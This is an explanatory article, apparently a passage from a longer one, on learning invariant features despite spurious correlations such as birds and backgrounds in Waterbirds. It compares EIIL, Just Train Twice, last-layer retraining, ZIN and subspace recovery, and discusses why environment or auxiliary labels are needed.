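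Data from a second hospital is worth collecting only if that hospital differs from the first in the right way. But group labels work within a single environment, as long as it contains some exceptions to the spurious correlation, such as the 56 waterbirds on land.

### Guessing the environments

If the training data contain exceptions, a learner might be able to find them without labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL that uses the mistakes of an ordinary network:

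1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that this network violates IRM's invariance condition as strongly as possible.
3. Train a new network on the two inferred environments, using IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

If the first network uses only the background, the best division puts the birds on their usual background in one environment and the rest in the other. The background then always indicates the right class in one environment and the wrong class in the other, which is the strongest possible contrast.

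On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy hardly changed. Group DRO, which was given the true group labels, reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy. EIIL worked better when the researchers stopped training the first network early. They suspect that a network learns easy features such as background colour first, so its early mistakes are more informative.

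On the coloured digits, EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy in the test environment and IRM with the true environments reached 65.5%, a difference within the uncertainty. The inferred environments can differ from each other far more than the original ones, which differ only mildly.

EIIL depends on the first network relying on the spurious feature. On the standard coloured digits, the network does learn colour. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels from 25% to below 10%, the network learned shape instead, and EIIL failed while ordinary training did well.

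### Training twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use the mistakes more directly. They briefly train a network, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on data in which those examples appear several times. Because the first network has mostly learned the easy association between birds and backgrounds, many of its mistakes are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

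Across four image and text tasks, including Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

How long the first network trains and how many times the training examples it misclassifies are repeated both matter a great deal. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the training set and leaves no misclassified examples to repeat. Liu and colleagues choose both settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and report that these labels are essential.

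The Waterbirds validation set is a fifth of the original training data, or about 1,200 images, so tagging only these takes a fifth of the work of tagging both sets. But this validation set is unusually helpful, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the backgrounds. If it has the same share of waterbirds as the training set, it contains about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A validation set with the training proportions would have about 14, and each would change the group's accuracy by seven points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings would be harder and noisier in that case.

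### Retraining only the last layer

A network that does badly on unusual backgrounds may still have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training ordinary networks on several versions of Waterbirds and replacing the backgrounds with plain grey at test time. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

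| Birds on their usual background in training | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even a network that never saw a bird on a mismatched background recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data when the background was removed. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them some of their knowledge of birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results with networks that were not pretrained, using artificial images made of two halves. In the hardest case, a simple digit in one half always matched the class, and the network did not learn to tell cars from trucks well in the other half.

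Their remedy is to keep the network's features and retrain only the last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The last layer decides how much weight each feature gets. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods and takes far less computing. It also needs fewer labels, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem and find enough waterbirds on land to balance the dataset.

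Kirichenko and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including those that infer the groups, all choose their settings on validation data with many examples from the rare groups. EIIL uses labels less directly on Waterbirds, where Creager and colleagues reused settings from earlier work when they could. They describe the results as optimistic because the researchers who chose those settings had access to some validation data. For toxic comments, Creager and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy.

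### Why pooled data can fit two answers

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which no method could succeed without outside information, so the need for it is not just a weakness of these methods. The example uses graphs, but the same problem arises with coloured digits.

Suppose shape disagrees with the label in 20% of images in both of two environments, so shape is the invariant feature. Colour disagrees in 10% of images in the first environment and 30% in the second. Within each environment, the two kinds of disagreement are independent. With 1,000 images from each, the counts are:

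| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 720 | 560 | 1,280 |
| Only shape matches | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Only colour matches | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Neither matches | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Shape disagrees | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Colour disagrees | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Environment labels allow a learner to detect that colour is unstable. In the pooled column, shape and colour each disagree with the label 20% of the time, and swapping the two features leaves the column unchanged. The same pooled data would result if colour were the invariant feature and shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. A million more images without environment labels would not distinguish these cases, because the proportions would be the same in both.

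The problem remains when the two percentages differ. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that for pooled data of this general kind, there is always another process, with different invariant features, that produces the same distribution. In the standard coloured digits, for example, shape disagrees with the label in 25% of the pooled images and colour in 15%. The same figures would arise if colour disagreed in 15% of images in both environments, while shape disagreed in 20% in one and 30% in the other.

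Lin and colleagues built that second dataset and tested several methods on both. The table shows percentage accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature usually indicates the wrong label.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL succeeds on the original digits because it assumes that the feature an ordinary network prefers is spurious. When that feature is actually the invariant one, EIIL discards the feature it should keep.

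Chen, Bian and colleagues try to exclude the ambiguous cases by assuming that one kind of feature, invariant or spurious, is more closely related to the label in every environment. This assumption rules out the example with 10%, 20% and 30%, where colour is the better predictor in one environment and the worse one in the other. But both versions of Lin and colleagues' digits satisfy it, because the better predictor is always the spurious feature in the original and always the invariant feature in the other version. The learner would still have to know which case applies, or have a model known to rely on the spurious feature. Chen, Bian and colleagues use an assistant model for this purpose.

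### When a date or a location is enough

Lin and colleagues show that the learner can do without environment labels if each example comes with suitable auxiliary information, such as the time or place of a photo. They give two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, the auxiliary information reveals nothing more about the label, so no way of dividing the data by it makes an invariant feature look unstable.
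- For every spurious feature, some way of dividing the data by the auxiliary information changes its relation to the label.

Under some further assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for their method to find the invariant features, and the method fails if either condition does not hold. In the example above, suppose every image has a date, with all the images from environment 1 taken before June and all those from environment 2 taken after. Splitting the data at June restores the first two columns of the table. Dates would not help if both environments had images from all year round.

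The learner cannot get the auxiliary information from the images and labels alone. If it can assign each image to any environment, it can put every image whose shape matches the label into one environment and the rest into the other. Shape then disagrees with the label 0% of the time in the first environment and 100% in the second, so it looks completely unstable. EIIL assigns images individually, which explains why it can reject an invariant feature.

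Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses auxiliary information to find the division of the data that makes the current features look least stable, and trains the network to find features that remain stable across it. They tested it on photos of celebrities, where the task was to recognise a smile and gender was the spurious factor. They gave ZIN tags for other attributes, such as youth, glasses and blond hair, but not for gender.

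| Method | Tags per photo | Worst test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 47.6 |
| ZIN | 1 other attribute | 47.6 |
| ZIN | 4 other attributes | 63.5 |
| ZIN | 7 other attributes | 67.3 |
| IRM | gender | 75.0 |

Seven tags per photo helped less than one tag for the right factor. Auxiliary information saves money only if it comes free with the data, as the location of a satellite image does. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ERM, 66.1% with ZIN using location and 62.5% with ZIN using climate. Climate is less suitable because it partly determines what grows in a place, which violates the first condition. A researcher needs to know about such a violation in advance because, as Chen, Bian and colleagues object, one cannot tell from the data alone whether the conditions hold.

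### A tenth of the labels

Background labels can also be given to only some of the images. Wang and colleagues took ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds, treated the two backgrounds as environments, and used subspace recovery to remove the feature directions that differ between them. They then reduced the share of training images with a background label.

| Images with a background label | Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
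|---|---|---|
| none | ERM | 62.9 |
| 10% | ISR-Mean | 73.4 |
| 50% | ISR-Cov | 80.9 |
| all | ISR-Mean | 76.1 |
| all | ISR-Cov | 82.5 |

With about 480 of the 4,795 labels, ISR-Mean gets four fifths of the improvement it gets with all of them. With half the labels, ISR-Cov gets more than nine tenths of its full improvement. Group DRO with every label is clearly better, at 90.8% in the same study.

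These savings exclude the validation labels. Wang and colleagues stopped training each network when its worst-group validation accuracy was highest, which requires group labels on about 1,200 more images. The experiment with 10% of the labels therefore used about 1,700 in total, most of them to decide when to stop training.

Another way to use a few group labels is to train a network to predict the rest. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a method, Spread Spurious Attribute, that does this and then runs group DRO with the predicted labels.

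### Pretrained models as labellers

Waterbirds is still a standard test. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside the celebrity-photo and toxic-comment datasets, and *NeuronTune* (2025) still calls it challenging to improve worst-group accuracy without group labels. A newer approach uses large pretrained models to name the nuisance factors or tag the images. These models have knowledge from outside the dataset, for example that a lake is not part of a duck, so the impossibility result for pooled data does not rule out this approach.

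A language model can easily propose candidate attributes, but it may propose too many to use. In *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o used captions from a general collection of photos to propose 12,848 attributes that might bias a classifier. Filtering by a score for social relevance left 3,857, which a human author then validated and sorted into five broad categories. Even the filtered list is too long for group DRO to use directly, since 3,857 yes-or-no attributes combined with a two-class label would make 2^3,858 groups. A person or an algorithm still has to choose the few attributes that matter for the task.

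*PRISM* (2025) notes that identifying the spurious attributes for an arbitrary set of classes requires prior knowledge of the task or an external dataset, and neither is always available. It uses a language model to guide the removal of spurious information from image and text representations.

Tagging images by their captions can be unreliable. *ConceptScope* (2025) compared its method for finding visual concepts with captions from two pretrained models, BLIP2 and LLaVA-NeXT. The captions were often generally accurate but left out the attribute in question. For a picture from the class "ant", one model described a fly and a bee, and the other described a grasshopper. Newer models may well write more specific captions, but a caption can't be used as a background label if it doesn't mention the background.

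Pretrained models can also generate the exceptions that a dataset lacks. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene, one with a suspected spurious feature and one without, and an image generator made ten pictures of each. This is an easy way to approximate an intervention, since it changes the suspected feature and is meant to leave the correct answer the same.

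The researchers kept a case if at least one of three large models differed in accuracy by at least 30 percentage points between the two sets. With ten pictures per set, that is only three pictures. If a model were right 70% of the time with or without the feature, chance alone would produce such a gap in the expected direction about 11% of the time. If three such models erred independently, at least one would show this gap in almost 30% of cases. More pictures per scene would make the test stricter at little cost, but would not reveal a spurious feature that nobody had suspected.
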